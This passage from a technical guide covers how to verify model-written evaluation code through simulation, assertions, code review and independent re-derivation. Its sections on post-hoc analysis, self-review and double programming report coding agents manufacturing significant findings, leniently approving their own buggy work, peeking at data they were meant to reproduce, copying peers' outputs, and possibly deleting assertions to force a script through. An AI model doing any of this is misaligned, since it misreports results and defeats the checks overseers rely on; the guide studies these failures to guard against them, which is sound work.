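The second fault makes intervals too wide. Suppose two models each score about 65%, their results on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, and the questions are independent. A script that treats the two sets of answers as unrelated gets a standard error for the difference of √(1.95² + 1.95²), or 2.75 points. A script that subtracts one model's result from the other's on each question gets 1.95 points. The first script raises false alarms only 0.6% of the time, but it detects a true difference of 5.5 points in only about half of the datasets, compared with 81% for the second. A tester who simulated only equal models and checked only for too many false alarms would miss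 this fault, so the data should also include a real difference.

Repeated runs can cause the opposite problem, making intervals too narrow. If the harness asks each of the 600 questions three times, the script has 1,800 rows but only 600 questions. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, repeated attempts at the same task had a correlation of 0.48 in a pilot. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) ran each of 15 tasks five times and found that intervals computed over tasks were typically about 1.5 times as wide as those computed over attempts.

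The right interval also depends on what the team wants to know. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) shows that an interval computed by pooling all the runs is too narrow for a model's accuracy on new problems of the same kind. For its accuracy on exactly these problems, the pooled interval was too wide, by a factor of 1.96 for the median model. A simulation should draw new documents in each repetition if the team wants to know about new problems, and keep the same documents and their difficulty if it wants to know about these exact ones. The document example needs new documents each time because Rule 7 of the specification treats documents as the independent units.

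Mishandled missing values are easy to detect because they shift the average. If 5% of the simulated runs crash and the true score is 65.0% with crashes counted as failures, a script that skips them will average 68.4%. That gap could be chance in one dataset, but not over 1,000 datasets, where the average is accurate to about 0.1 points. If the real harness crashes more often on long documents, the simulation should too.

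The last fault in the table gets worse quickly as more models are compared. *OpenGameEval* compared 13 models, which makes 78 pairs. If all 13 were equally good, an uncorrected script would find about four "significant" differences on average at the 0.05 level. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no true difference. The benchmark uses Holm's method, which compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/78, the next with 0.05/77, and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, applies a correction like this to every pair, including those the user doesn't plan to report. Using such a library leaves less new code to test, but the author model can still pass it the wrong rows.

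Without instructions, a model may not correct for multiple comparisons. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski asked Claude Code for interesting patterns in data on 100 people. Claude Code tried all the pairwise correlations and group comparisons and led with a link between more education and fewer leisure activities (*p* = 0.019). Among 50 unrelated pairs of variables, about one would have a *p*-value that low by chance.

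### Checks inside the script

Simulation tests the script on invented files, but the real file may have problems that nobody thought to simulate. *Assertions* are lines that stop a script if a stated condition is false, and they run every time on the real data. For the document example, they could look like this:

```python
assert len(tasks) == 600
table = tasks.merge(replies, on=["document", "question"],
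                    how="left", validate="one_to_one")
assert len(table) == 600
assert table["grade"].isin([0, 1]).all()
assert correct + incorrect + declined + unreadable + crashed == 600
assert 0 <= low <= score <= high <= 1
```

Comparing row counts before and after the join shows whether it has lost or multiplied rows, as in the merge that turned two five-row tables into 25 rows. The `validate` option also stops the script if a question appears twice in either table. Row counts alone would not have prevented the 68.4% figure, because this join keeps all 600 tasks even if the 30 crashed runs left no reply. The table then has the right length but is missing 30 grades. The check that every grade is 0 or 1 finds the missing grades, and the author model then has to follow the specification and record them as failures.

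The fourth assertion is the check on totals that rule 7 requires. The fifth catches a score of 65 where the rest of the code expects 0.65, and an interval that does not contain its score. The 3.8-point margin still passes every assertion, because none of them checks whether an interval is too narrow.

Python skips assertions in optimized mode, and a coding agent trying to get a script to finish may delete an assertion or suppress its error. The server that runs the official tests should therefore repeat the most important checks on the script's output.

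Numbers can also change between the script and the written report. The text of *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) gives the gap between two groups of agents as −5.7, but according to Gunsilius and colleagues, the results in the paper's supplementary figure indicate −4.2. A script that writes its numbers directly into the report prevents copying errors and numbers left over from an earlier version.

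### Analyses chosen after seeing the results

A script can pass all these tests and still produce a false finding if its author tried several analyses and kept the most striking one. Gunsilius and colleagues measured how often coding agents do this. They simulated 100 trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, measured at two points in time. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The agents could choose the outcome, the subgroup and the details of the statistical model, and the prompt asked for a "compelling, defensible finding".

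| Agent | Trials in which it reported a significant effect |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

The scripts were sound. When the researchers ran scripts that GPT-6-Luna had written in a companion experiment on new data with no effect, the scripts gave false alarms 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, close to the 5% that a correct script should give. The false findings came from using the same data to choose the analysis and to test it. A simulation can detect this only if it repeats the agent's whole search, not just the finished script.

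The request for a compelling finding surely raised these rates, but teams make similar requests when they ask a model to lead with the clearest result. GPT-6.1-Sol and the two Claude models corrected nearly all of their significant findings for multiple tests in their reports, but they never returned the corrected *p*-value as the headline. The corrections were also inconsistent. When GPT-6.1-Sol reanalysed random parts of a dataset on minimum wages, its count of tests ranged from 6 to 194.

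Gunsilius and colleagues propose a remedy that uses the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of the data. They draw many smaller samples from the data and sort them by whether the chosen analysis looks at least as significant there as it did originally. Then they run a fresh agent on each sample and count how often it picks the same analysis. If it does so in a share *a*₁ of the favourable samples and *a*₀ of the others, the corrected value is

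*p* (corrected) = *p* × *a*₁ / (*p* × *a*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *a*₀)

In a study of immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna reported *p* = 0.012. Fresh agents picked the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable samples but 32 of 500 others, and correcting for this difference raises the *p*-value to 0.030. In the simulated trials, a test based on this correction cut false findings from 98% to 5.1%. When the programme had a modest real effect, the corrected test detected it in 49.5% of trials, compared with 78.8% for a test of the right outcome chosen in advance. The method suits exploratory research. For an evaluation, where the team usually knows beforehand what it wants to compare, writing the analysis into the specification takes less work and is more sensitive.

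Reading a finished analysis offers little protection against a biased conclusion. Miao and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 opposing beliefs about questions such as immigration or the health effects of coffee. The agents tended to reach conclusions that matched their beliefs, even when the data had been shuffled to remove any relationship, and 86% of their analyses passed a methods review by another model. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports a similar effect in 4,946 runs of four older models. Agents encouraged to look for support for a hypothesis found it 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told that the hypothesis was implausible.

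Newer models seem harder to steer with an assigned opinion. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment and found the same effect with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. However, GPT-6-Luna also reported a false finding in 98% of the simulated trials, so a model that ignores an assigned opinion can still pick significant results.

The specification should also define what result would count as support. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) asked Claude Code to choose, among defensible analyses, the one closest to a hypothesis. This instruction hardly changed Claude Code's estimates, but it did change its verdicts. Under this instruction, 12 of the 20 plans had no rule for reaching a verdict, and at least 10 of those 12 runs ended with a verdict of support. Under the ordinary prompt, 9 plans had no rule, and 2 of those runs ended with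 a verdict of support. A rule for the document example could be "Model A is better if the 95% interval for the question-by-question difference, clustered by document, is entirely above zero."

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) comes with a numbered log of every departure from its plan, including two defects in its own validity check. Such a log lets readers judge whether a change came before or after the results.

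### METR's time-horizon correction

Experienced evaluators also publish wrong statistics. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. On 3 March 2026, METR reported in the update log of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it had corrected a "regularization mistake". The correction lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

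METR (2026) explains the error. The script fits a curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

probability of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon, β is the steepness of the curve, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The script should have chosen the *h* and β that made the observed results most likely, but it also subtracted a penalty of β², which favoured flatter curves. This raised the time horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Scikit-learn, a popular Python library, includes such a penalty in logistic regression by default, so an author model that writes the shortest possible code for the fit will probably include one too.

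METR does not say that a model wrote the faulty code. A known-answer test would probably have exposed the error. The tester would invent a model with a time horizon of, say, 12 hours, simulate its successes and failures on METR's roughly 230 tasks many times, and check whether the average estimate was 12 hours. A single real estimate couldn't reveal the problem, because METR's intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, and a 20% error is small in comparison.

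The same post describes a problem that this simulation would miss. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its results. The fitted curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few of them make it flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task. A simulation that draws its results from the same curve never produces those unexpected failures, so the script would pass. A property-based test would catch the problem by checking that turning failures into successes never lowers the estimate.

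No alternative curve is obviously correct. Other reasonable choices lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 35%, though the results mostly stayed within the published intervals.

### When the simulator shares the mistake

When the same model writes a script and its simulator, the simulation checks the script against that model's own assumptions about the data. If the model treats all 600 answers as independent, it may well write a simulator that draws them independently, and the textbook interval will then have 95% coverage. If it treats crashed runs as not counting, it will define the true score as the accuracy of completed runs, and the script that prints 68.4% will pass. Asking a different model to write the simulator helps, but that model may make the same mistake, as in the clinical-data study.

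The simulator may also omit a source of error that nobody has considered. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied scores that depend on a judge model. Another judge, or another wording of its instructions, would have given different scores, and ordinary standard errors ignore this variation. In two applications, the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included it. With more data, the confidence intervals were less likely to contain the true value, because they shrank while the error from the judge stayed the same.

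A person should take the simulator's main assumptions from the specification: what the true score means, which units are independent, and what happens to crashed runs. The team can also estimate the correlation within documents from the real results and use it in the simulation.

The team can check the simulation by planting faults in copies of the script, as it would for a grader. In one copy, it can replace the clustered interval with the textbook one and rerun the simulation. If the coverage stays at 95%, the simulated documents have no correlation and the simulation has not tested the clustering. A second copy that skips crashed runs should give an average of 68.4%. If it still gives 65.0%, the simulator either never produces a crash or has the wrong definition of the true score, and someone has to compare its code with rule 3 to find out which.

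## Reviewing the code, by people and by models

Checking a simulator against rule 3 requires reading its code, and some other faults can also be found only by reading. A test shows what the code does with the chosen inputs. A reader can also notice an untested case or a decision that the specification doesn't mention. But a model can write a harness, a grader and an analysis script faster than a person can study them, so a reviewer with limited time should start with the lines where an unnoticed error would do the most harm.

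### What to read first

1. The definition of success. In the document example, this is the prompt that tells the subject model how to answer, the function that extracts the number, and the comparison with the reference answer. A fault here can affect all 600 questions.
2. Filters and joins, including any line that removes duplicates or empty cells. After each one, the reviewer should be able to say how many rows remain.
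3. Error handling. For every exception handler, retry and time limit, the reviewer asks what ends up in the results file when something fails.
4. Default values. Some are in the code, such as `task.get("tolerance", 0.5)`, which supplies a tolerance of 0.5 wherever the task file has none. Others are in the libraries and don't appear in the code at all, like the penalty in scikit-learn's logistic regression. The reviewer has to list the library calls that affect the score and look up the settings that the code leaves out.
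5. Everything else, such as logging, charts and command-line options.

Marking the line of code that carries out each rule in the specification also helps. This shows which rules the author model left out and which lines affect the score without being based on any rule.

### A broad exception handler in fifteen lines

This function from a draft of the harness asks one question and returns the group that the result belongs to:

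```python
def run_question(task, model):
    group = "incorrect"
    try:
        text = load_document(task["document"])
        reply = model.ask(text, task["question"])
        answer = extract(reply)
        if declined(reply):
            group = "declined"
        elif answer is None:
            group = "unreadable"
        elif abs(answer - task["reference"]) <= task["tolerance"]:
            group = "correct"
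    except Exception:
        pass
    return group
```

Suppose the connection drops while `model.ask` is waiting for a reply. Python raises an exception and jumps to `except Exception`, which catches nearly every kind of error. The next line, `pass`, does nothing, so the function returns its initial value, "incorrect". The results file then records a wrong answer even though the subject model didn't give an answer.

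The script still reports 390/600, or 65.0%, because rule 3 counts a crash as incorrect anyway. Even the test run with 30 planned crashes passes, unless the team compares the groups as well as the score. But the counts that rule 7 requires now show no crashes instead of 30, so nobody can work out that the score might have been as high as 70.0% with a better connection. If a longer outage made 200 runs fail and the subject model answered the others as well as before, the script would report about 46%, and nothing in the results would show that the network was the cause.

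The handler hides programming errors too. The `extract` function returns a `Decimal`, Python's exact decimal type. If the task file is in JSON, Python by default reads 412.5 as a floating-point number and raises an error when the code subtracts it from a `Decimal`. The handler catches that error, so every numerical answer counts as incorrect if the reference answer has a decimal point, while questions with whole-number references work normally. A test run that submits the reference answers would expose this fault, but not the lost connections.

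The repair is to catch only the expected errors, around the one line that can cause them:

```python
    try:
        reply = model.ask(text, task["question"])
    except (ConnectionError, TimeoutError):
        return "crashed"
```

Any other error now stops the evaluation, including the error for a document that is too long for the subject model. The first such document will interrupt the run, and somebody will have to add this error to the list. This is a nuisance, but it means a person decides whether the error belongs there.

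### What model reviewers catch and miss

A model can review all the code in minutes, including the parts that a person skips. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how well five models can judge, without running a program, whether it meets its description. For each of more than 700 short programming tasks from three benchmarks, they paired a correct solution with a faulty one. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. Another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. The table shows how often each model rejected correct solutions on HumanEval, one of the benchmarks.

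| Model | Yes or no only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

Asking only for an explanation had mixed effects, but on all three benchmarks every model rejected more correct code with the longest prompt than with the shortest. The longest prompt also usually reduced the share of faulty programs that a model accepted. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HumanEval, that share fell from 2.4% to 0.6%. Part of the effect may come from the wording, since a prompt that describes what to do after a "no" implies that the code has a fault to find.

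These rates matter most when most of the code is correct. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 100 functions, 10 of them faulty, at its HumanEval rates for the longest prompt, it would reject all 10 faulty functions and about 32 of the 90 correct ones, so about three in four rejections would be false alarms.

Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 rejections of correct code. In almost half (48.2%), the models claimed a mistake in the logic, often without an example that would show it. In another 14.1% they cited a requirement that the description did not contain, and in 13.2% they alleged a boundary error. Some of the complaints may have been fair, because many descriptions in MBPP, the largest of the three benchmarks, are only a sentence long and can be read in more than one way.

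Model reviewers look much less thorough in *Beyond Blind Spots* (Fandina, Farchi and colleagues, 2026), an IBM Research study of programs in COBOL, an old language still common in business software. A model generated 100 programs, each with several subtle errors, which experts confirmed. Four model reviewers that IBM already used in production found about 45% to 63% of the errors. The researchers then wrote a simple checker that searches a program for more than 30 known kinds of error, and added its findings to the reviewers' prompts as hints. With hints, the reviewers found 48% to 74.1% of the errors, depending on the model and the prompt.

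Even these figures may be too high. Nobody knew the exact number of errors, so Fandina and colleagues counted only those that the checker or the unaided reviewer had found, which leaves out any that both missed. Reviewers with hints also found only about 45% to 70% of what the same reviewers had reported without them. Fandina and colleagues attribute this to the reviewers' attention shifting toward the hinted errors. Some of the drop may be ordinary variation, since a second run without hints would probably not have repeated every finding either.

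The two studies differ so much on missed faults partly because they scored reviewers differently. In the first, a reviewer got credit for rejecting a faulty program even if it objected to the wrong line, whereas in the second it had to identify each of several errors. When a reviewer says that code has a problem, that is therefore weak evidence that it has found the problem.

Fandina and colleagues also observed that the reviewers were bad at noticing what was missing, such as a status check after opening a file. The script that reported 68.4% has an omission of this kind. Each of its lines looks reasonable, but it lacks a line that counts missing grades as failures.

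A team can generate similar hints with a short search of its own code for suspicious patterns: `except Exception`, `dropna`, `fillna`, `how="inner"`, and every call to `mean`. It should run the reviewer once with the list of matches and once without it, then combine the findings.

Most of the models in these studies are far behind today's, so current reviewers probably do better, though how much better is unclear. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a change that would have broken a service's login system, which the automated reviewer flagged and the engineer admitted to overlooking. In another case, the reviewer found an old type mismatch, in code next to the change under review, that was silently wiping stored encryption keys. Anthropic sells the tool and chose these examples. It also reports that its engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but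 it gives no rate of missed faults. Some model-written graders are still too strict. In tests by Yin and colleagues, those written by GPT-6-astra rejected about a third of valid solutions.

The false alarms are manageable if every finding must include an input and the result that the specification requires for it. The team runs the code on that input, dismisses the finding if the result is right, and otherwise adds the input as a new test. Jin and Chen propose a similar filter, which runs both the original program and the reviewer's corrected version on a set of tests to see whether the correction was needed.

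### Separating the builder from the reviewer

The easiest way to get a review is to ask the model that just wrote the code, in the same session. An engineer at Anthropic who built a system for long programming jobs found that agents asked to judge their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. The tendency was strongest for matters of taste, such as web design, but agents also judged poorly on work whose outcome could be checked.

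One likely reason is that the session still contains the reasoning behind the code. If the model that wrote the code decided earlier that a wrong answer counts as a failed run, it will probably judge its retry condition by that definition and find it correct. Anthropic's *give claude a feedback loop* recommends a final check in a new session without the earlier conversation, so that the assumptions behind the code don't affect the verdict.

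The engineer's separate evaluator still tended to be lenient towards a language model's work, even in a fresh session. In early runs it found real bugs, gave reasons why they didn't matter, and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed unusual cases. The engineer read its logs for judgments that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions, and the grading became reasonable only after several rounds of this. Making a separate evaluator sceptical was still much easier than making the builder critical of its own work.

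Before each stage, the builder and evaluator also agreed on written criteria for finishing it, 27 of them in one case. The engineer asked this system and a single agent, both running on Claude Opus 4.5, to each write a program for making simple video games. The single agent's version looked fine, but the games didn't respond to the player. The full system produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much. This was one comparison, and the full system also had a planning agent, so the better result can't be credited entirely to the evaluator. With Opus 4.6, the engineer found the evaluator useful only for the parts of a job that the builder could not yet do reliably alone.

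This leniency is compatible with the strictness that Jin and Chen measured, because the settings differed. Their models judged short, isolated programs with a prompt that invited objections, whereas the engineer's evaluator judged a large project in a process aimed at finishing it. A reviewer's strictness depends on the model, the prompt and the setting, so a team should measure it. The team can give the reviewer the correct grader and the ten faulty copies from the mutation test, in random order and in separate sessions. A reviewer that approves most of the faulty copies is too lenient, and one that rejects the correct grader along with the faulty copies is too strict.

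*Cross model verification*, a set of course slides from UT Austin, goes further by using a reviewer model from another developer. A fresh session of Claude reviews changes written by OpenAI's Codex, and vice versa. The reviewer can read the code, but only the builder can edit it. One slide contrasts this with giving the reviewer the builder's full transcript and asking whether it agrees with the diagnosis. A reviewer that starts from the builder's account is likely to check whether the account makes sense rather than whether the code does. For the document example, the reviewer should get the specification, the code and a few rows of the task file, but not the author model's summary of its work.

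A model from another developer may notice problems that models from the same developer as the one that wrote the code overlook, although models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop* advises that a model's findings should not approve or block a change on their own, and that a person responsible for the code should still approve it.

### Whether people must understand the code

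The Claude Code team has gone further in replacing human reviewers. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) and two colleagues call the question "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy for asking what could go wrong and which check should catch it. Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. Before anyone proposes a change, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the work in a fresh context. Several agents then search for bugs in parallel, others vote on each finding, and unresolved findings block the change. A classifier uses the risk to decide whether zero, one or two people must approve the change, and some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team wants most changes to involve at most one human, who may be the change's author.

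From June to September 2026, the number of accepted changes more than doubled, while the share the team later had to undo fell by more than 40%. This was not a controlled experiment, and the models and the release process may have changed in the same months. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights another claim by the team, that nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase in mind.

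Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describes this development as a series of steps. At the third step, a team asks what context the model was missing instead of whether somebody read the code, and people spend their time improving specifications and automatic checks. Cherny places Anthropic at the third step and says he has reached the fourth. He says the move requires Claude to be able to verify its work from end to end, and warns teams to build trust in these checks before they automate more.

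The main objection is that nobody can automatically verify that a program does what its specification means. A specification never covers everything, and programmers discover many of the open questions only while writing the code, so deciding whether the result is faithful takes judgment. Repeated testing and repair can't replace that judgment, because it removes only the errors that the checks detect. In Necula's experiment, retries turned most crashes into correct answers but hardly reduced silent errors.

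Evaluation code benefits from both automatic checks and human review. Much of the document example can be checked automatically, and testing the grader against the 23 hand-worked answers shows more about whether it works than an hour of reading would. But the sentence "If a run fails, run it again" could be read two ways, and a program based on either reading would pass tests written by someone who shared that reading. A person who reads `if run.crashed or run.grade == 0` and knows what the evaluation is for can see that it gives the subject model more attempts at tasks it failed.

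If a faulty change to Claude Code gets through, somebody notices that the product misbehaves and the team undoes it. Evaluators mostly lack this protection because a wrong score can look as plausible as a correct one. Nobody undoes a faulty change that turned 65.0% into 68.4%, so a low rate of undone changes would be weak evidence of an analysis script's quality.

*write code not specs* (2026), a developer's blog post, gives a more personal reason for understanding the system. The developer stays responsible for it however good the agent becomes, and so wants to keep understanding how it works over the long term, even once the agent maintains 99% of it. The post compares the work to building a factory, where people have to make prototype parts by hand before they know what good quality looks like at each stage. It concedes that this may be partly a matter of preference.

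Osmani (2026), who also co-wrote the Claude Code team's article, once advised people to review every line of generated code but no longer does. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani says every change still needs some review and a person who is responsible for the decision to ship it. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* similarly leaves style, bugs and tests to Claude and reserves human review for places where subject expertise is important.

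For a single evaluation, the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Reading every change became impractical at Anthropic because its main codebase went from about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. In the document example, by contrast, the lines that decide what counts as correct would fit on a page or two. The person responsible for the score can understand those lines and leave the charting code to a model. An organisation with hundreds of evaluations has a harder choice, but it can still limit human reading to the definitions of success and the results that decisions depend on.

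### Errors in the welcome direction

Relying on later correction is also a weakness in research because people are more likely to investigate results that disappoint them. If a team expects its own model to score 65%, somebody will promptly reread the grader after a score of 58%, but the team may well start writing up a score of 72% without checking it.

Checking only the unwelcome results makes the typical score more accurate but biases the set as a whole. Suppose a team runs many evaluations, and each contains a coding error that moves the score by 3.4 points, upward in half of them and downward in the other half. If nobody investigates, every score is wrong but the average is right. If the team repairs all the downward errors and none of the upward ones, half the scores become correct but the average is 1.7 points too high.

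Cases from earlier sections fit this pattern, though none proves it. The CORE-Bench maintainers regraded only tasks that Opus 4.5 had failed. Most of the grader faults that Liu and colleagues logged caused correct work to be rejected. But the researchers usually suspected the model under test first, so people don't reliably check the code even when a score is unwelcome.

The purpose of the test determines which direction of error is welcome. When a company tests whether its model can help with a cyberattack, a low score is reassuring. The fifteen-line function above would then err in the welcome direction, because every lost connection would look like something the model couldn't do.

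The simplest protection is to finish the review before anyone sees the score. The script can print the number of rows and the number of crashes but withhold the percentage until the reviewer has approved the code. The team can also write down the range it expects in advance, say 58% to 72%, and reopen the review if the score is above or below it.

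## Deriving the result a second time

A wrong score can easily fall inside the range a team wrote down in advance. The score of 68.4% lies between 58% and 72%, so the team would not have reopened the review. Another person or a model can still expose the error by deriving the result independently.

### How to run the second derivation

In the document example, the second author gets the seven rules, the task file, and the replies and run records that the harness saved. The second author does not see the first code or its output, including the grades.

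As with the tests, permissions have to enforce this. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses on the same stock-market data. In trial runs without isolation, agents found and copied each other's outputs, so in the real experiment they worked in isolated containers. Deliberately showing the agents earlier results also spoiled the comparison. After they read the five top-rated reports, their estimates moved much closer together in several groups, but mostly through imitation. On a question about trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured it in dollars switched to counting shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars.

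With the separation in place, the work has four steps:

1. The second author writes and runs the program, then saves the code and all its tables where neither author can edit them.
2. A short script compares the two sets of tables in the order of the pipeline: rows after the join, extracted answers, grades, group counts, and finally the score and its interval.
3. At the first table that differs, somebody looks at the rows concerned and finds the rule that settles which program is right.
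4. That person records the cause, which may lie in either program, in the specification or in the raw data. Only then does anyone change the code.

The intermediate tables matter because errors can cancel. Suppose the first grader still has two faults from its early draft. It cannot parse "€412.5m", so it marks five of the subject model's correct answers wrong, and it parses "412,500" as 412, so it marks five wrong answers correct.

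| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Questions after the join | 600 | 600 |
| Correct | 390 | 390 |
| Incorrect | 163 | 168 |
| Declined | 5 | 5 |
| Unreadable | 12 | 7 |
| Crashed | 30 | 30 |
| Score | 65.0% | 65.0% |

The programs produce the same score but disagree about ten questions. Another subject model might write the euro sign more often, and then the two faults would no longer cancel.

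Counts and grades should match exactly. The limits of the interval may differ by about a tenth of a point if one program resamples documents at random, and the team should decide beforehand how large a difference to accept.

Some differences between the two results come from the specification. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to recompute 72 coefficients from a published study of immigration and support for welfare. With the original code, the agents reproduced the published results. Without it, Claude Code matched the exact figures and significance marks less than 1% of the time on average, and Codex did so 39.4% of the time in its best condition. The agents agreed with the study far more often on the direction and significance of an effect.

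Most of the persistent mismatches that the researchers inspected came from undocumented choices in the study, such as how to treat the value 999,996, which stood for "no answer" in the income data. Another mismatch came from a misprint that gave a coefficient two significance stars when it should have had one under the study's own legend. A team that finds such a difference should amend the specification or correct the data, because adjusting the second program until the numbers match would hide the problem.

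### Double programming in clinical trials

Drug companies have long checked their statistics this way. In *double programming*, a second programmer independently recreates a dataset or table and compares it with the first version. Finnemeyer and Phares describe current practice in *Next Generation QC Workflow Optimization*, written for a working group of PHUSE, an industry association for clinical data. The group's survey suggests that companies consistently use full double programming for the standardised datasets behind their results. For tables and figures, their methods range from having a colleague review the work to writing three separate programs.

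Regulators ask for accurate, traceable and reproducible results but mostly leave the method open, although the British regulator suggests double programming as one technique in its guide. Companies often prefer double programming to code review, which they consider less effective. They also write or adapt most analysis programs for a single trial, so they have not thought it worth putting each one through the full testing process for general software. Evaluation scripts, too, are mostly written or adapted for a single use.

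Finnemeyer and Phares also describe the method's weaknesses. It needs two programmers for one result. The second programmer usually checks against the first one's output, and in the worst case ends up reverse-engineering that output, errors included. Both programmers work from the same plan and data, so they may misunderstand the plan or data in the same way.

Finnemeyer and Phares therefore recommend reserving the full procedure for outputs where errors are likely and would be serious. British clinical trials units have worked on a similar policy in *Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming*. For an evaluation, this would mean re-deriving the headline score, its interval and any comparison that a decision depends on, but not every chart.

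The second program takes people much less work if a model writes it. *Eliminating QC Programming Duplication Through Claude AI-Assisted Independent Code Generation* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) proposes this for trials at companies like Merck, where both authors work. One instance of Claude writes the main program and another writes the checking program, in separate sessions with separate credentials. The second instance receives the specification and the source data, but access controls prevent it from reading the first program and its logs. Before writing code, it lists each variable's source, rule, unusual cases and open questions. A person reviews this list and answers the questions.

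Yan and Zhang tested the checking half on public data from an Alzheimer's trial with 254 participants. Claude's programs recreated variables in five datasets, with average match rates of 97.1% to 100% across the datasets. Claude also flagged 11 gaps in the specification before writing any code, and Yan and Zhang judged all of them genuine. The work took about 84 minutes, including 46 minutes of human review, compared with an estimated three to five days for a programmer.

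However, the comparison was with validated datasets, so it measured how often the second program was right, not whether it would expose errors in a first program that Claude had also written. Yan and Zhang acknowledge that two instances of the same model tend to misread a specification in the same way, and they rely on the human reviewer as the independent check.

A match rate of 97% also leaves many differences to explain. In the weakest dataset, one variable matched in only 90.9% of 12,463 records, so more than 1,100 differed. In the document example, a 3% mismatch would be 18 questions, enough to move the score by three points.

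One of Claude's checking programs also read the validated dataset it was supposed to recreate. The specification didn't include a rule for grouping small trial sites, so the program took the grouping from the finished data. An automated code review caught this. Yan and Zhang expect access controls to prevent it in real use, which is another reason to enforce the separation technically.

### Programs that fail together

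A *common-mode failure* occurs when several separately written programs go wrong on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) measured how often this happens. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted reference program.

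Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post comparing the experiment with its recent repetition. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer in borderline cases because of rounding.

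One of Knight and Leveson's explanations for these shared faults is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people tend to make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, since they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five coding agents running a total of 23 models. The agents wrote 69 programs in Python, Rust and Pascal from the original specification, and 48 of them passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a run of a million test inputs, two or more of these 48 programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

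The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points. A long, flat triangle fits inside a much smaller circle whose diameter is the longest side, so these programs could report that the points did not fit when they did. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several agents. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

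Ron and colleagues also simulated a vote in every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. A large part of this drop came from outvoting one bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each, so the improvement over a typical set of programs was much smaller than the overall drop. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three members share.

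Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the theoretical benefit of voting survives such overlaps. Twelve models solved 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. After discarding programs that failed basic tests, the researchers calculated:

share of the ideal gain = (*R*(vote) − *R*(single)) / (*R*(independent) − *R*(single))

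Here *R* is reliability, the probability of passing every test for a problem. *R*(single) is the average for one program, *R*(vote) is the reliability with majority voting, and *R*(independent) is what voting would achieve if failures were independent. Reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. These gains are 0.43 and 0.44, respectively, of the gains expected with independent failures.

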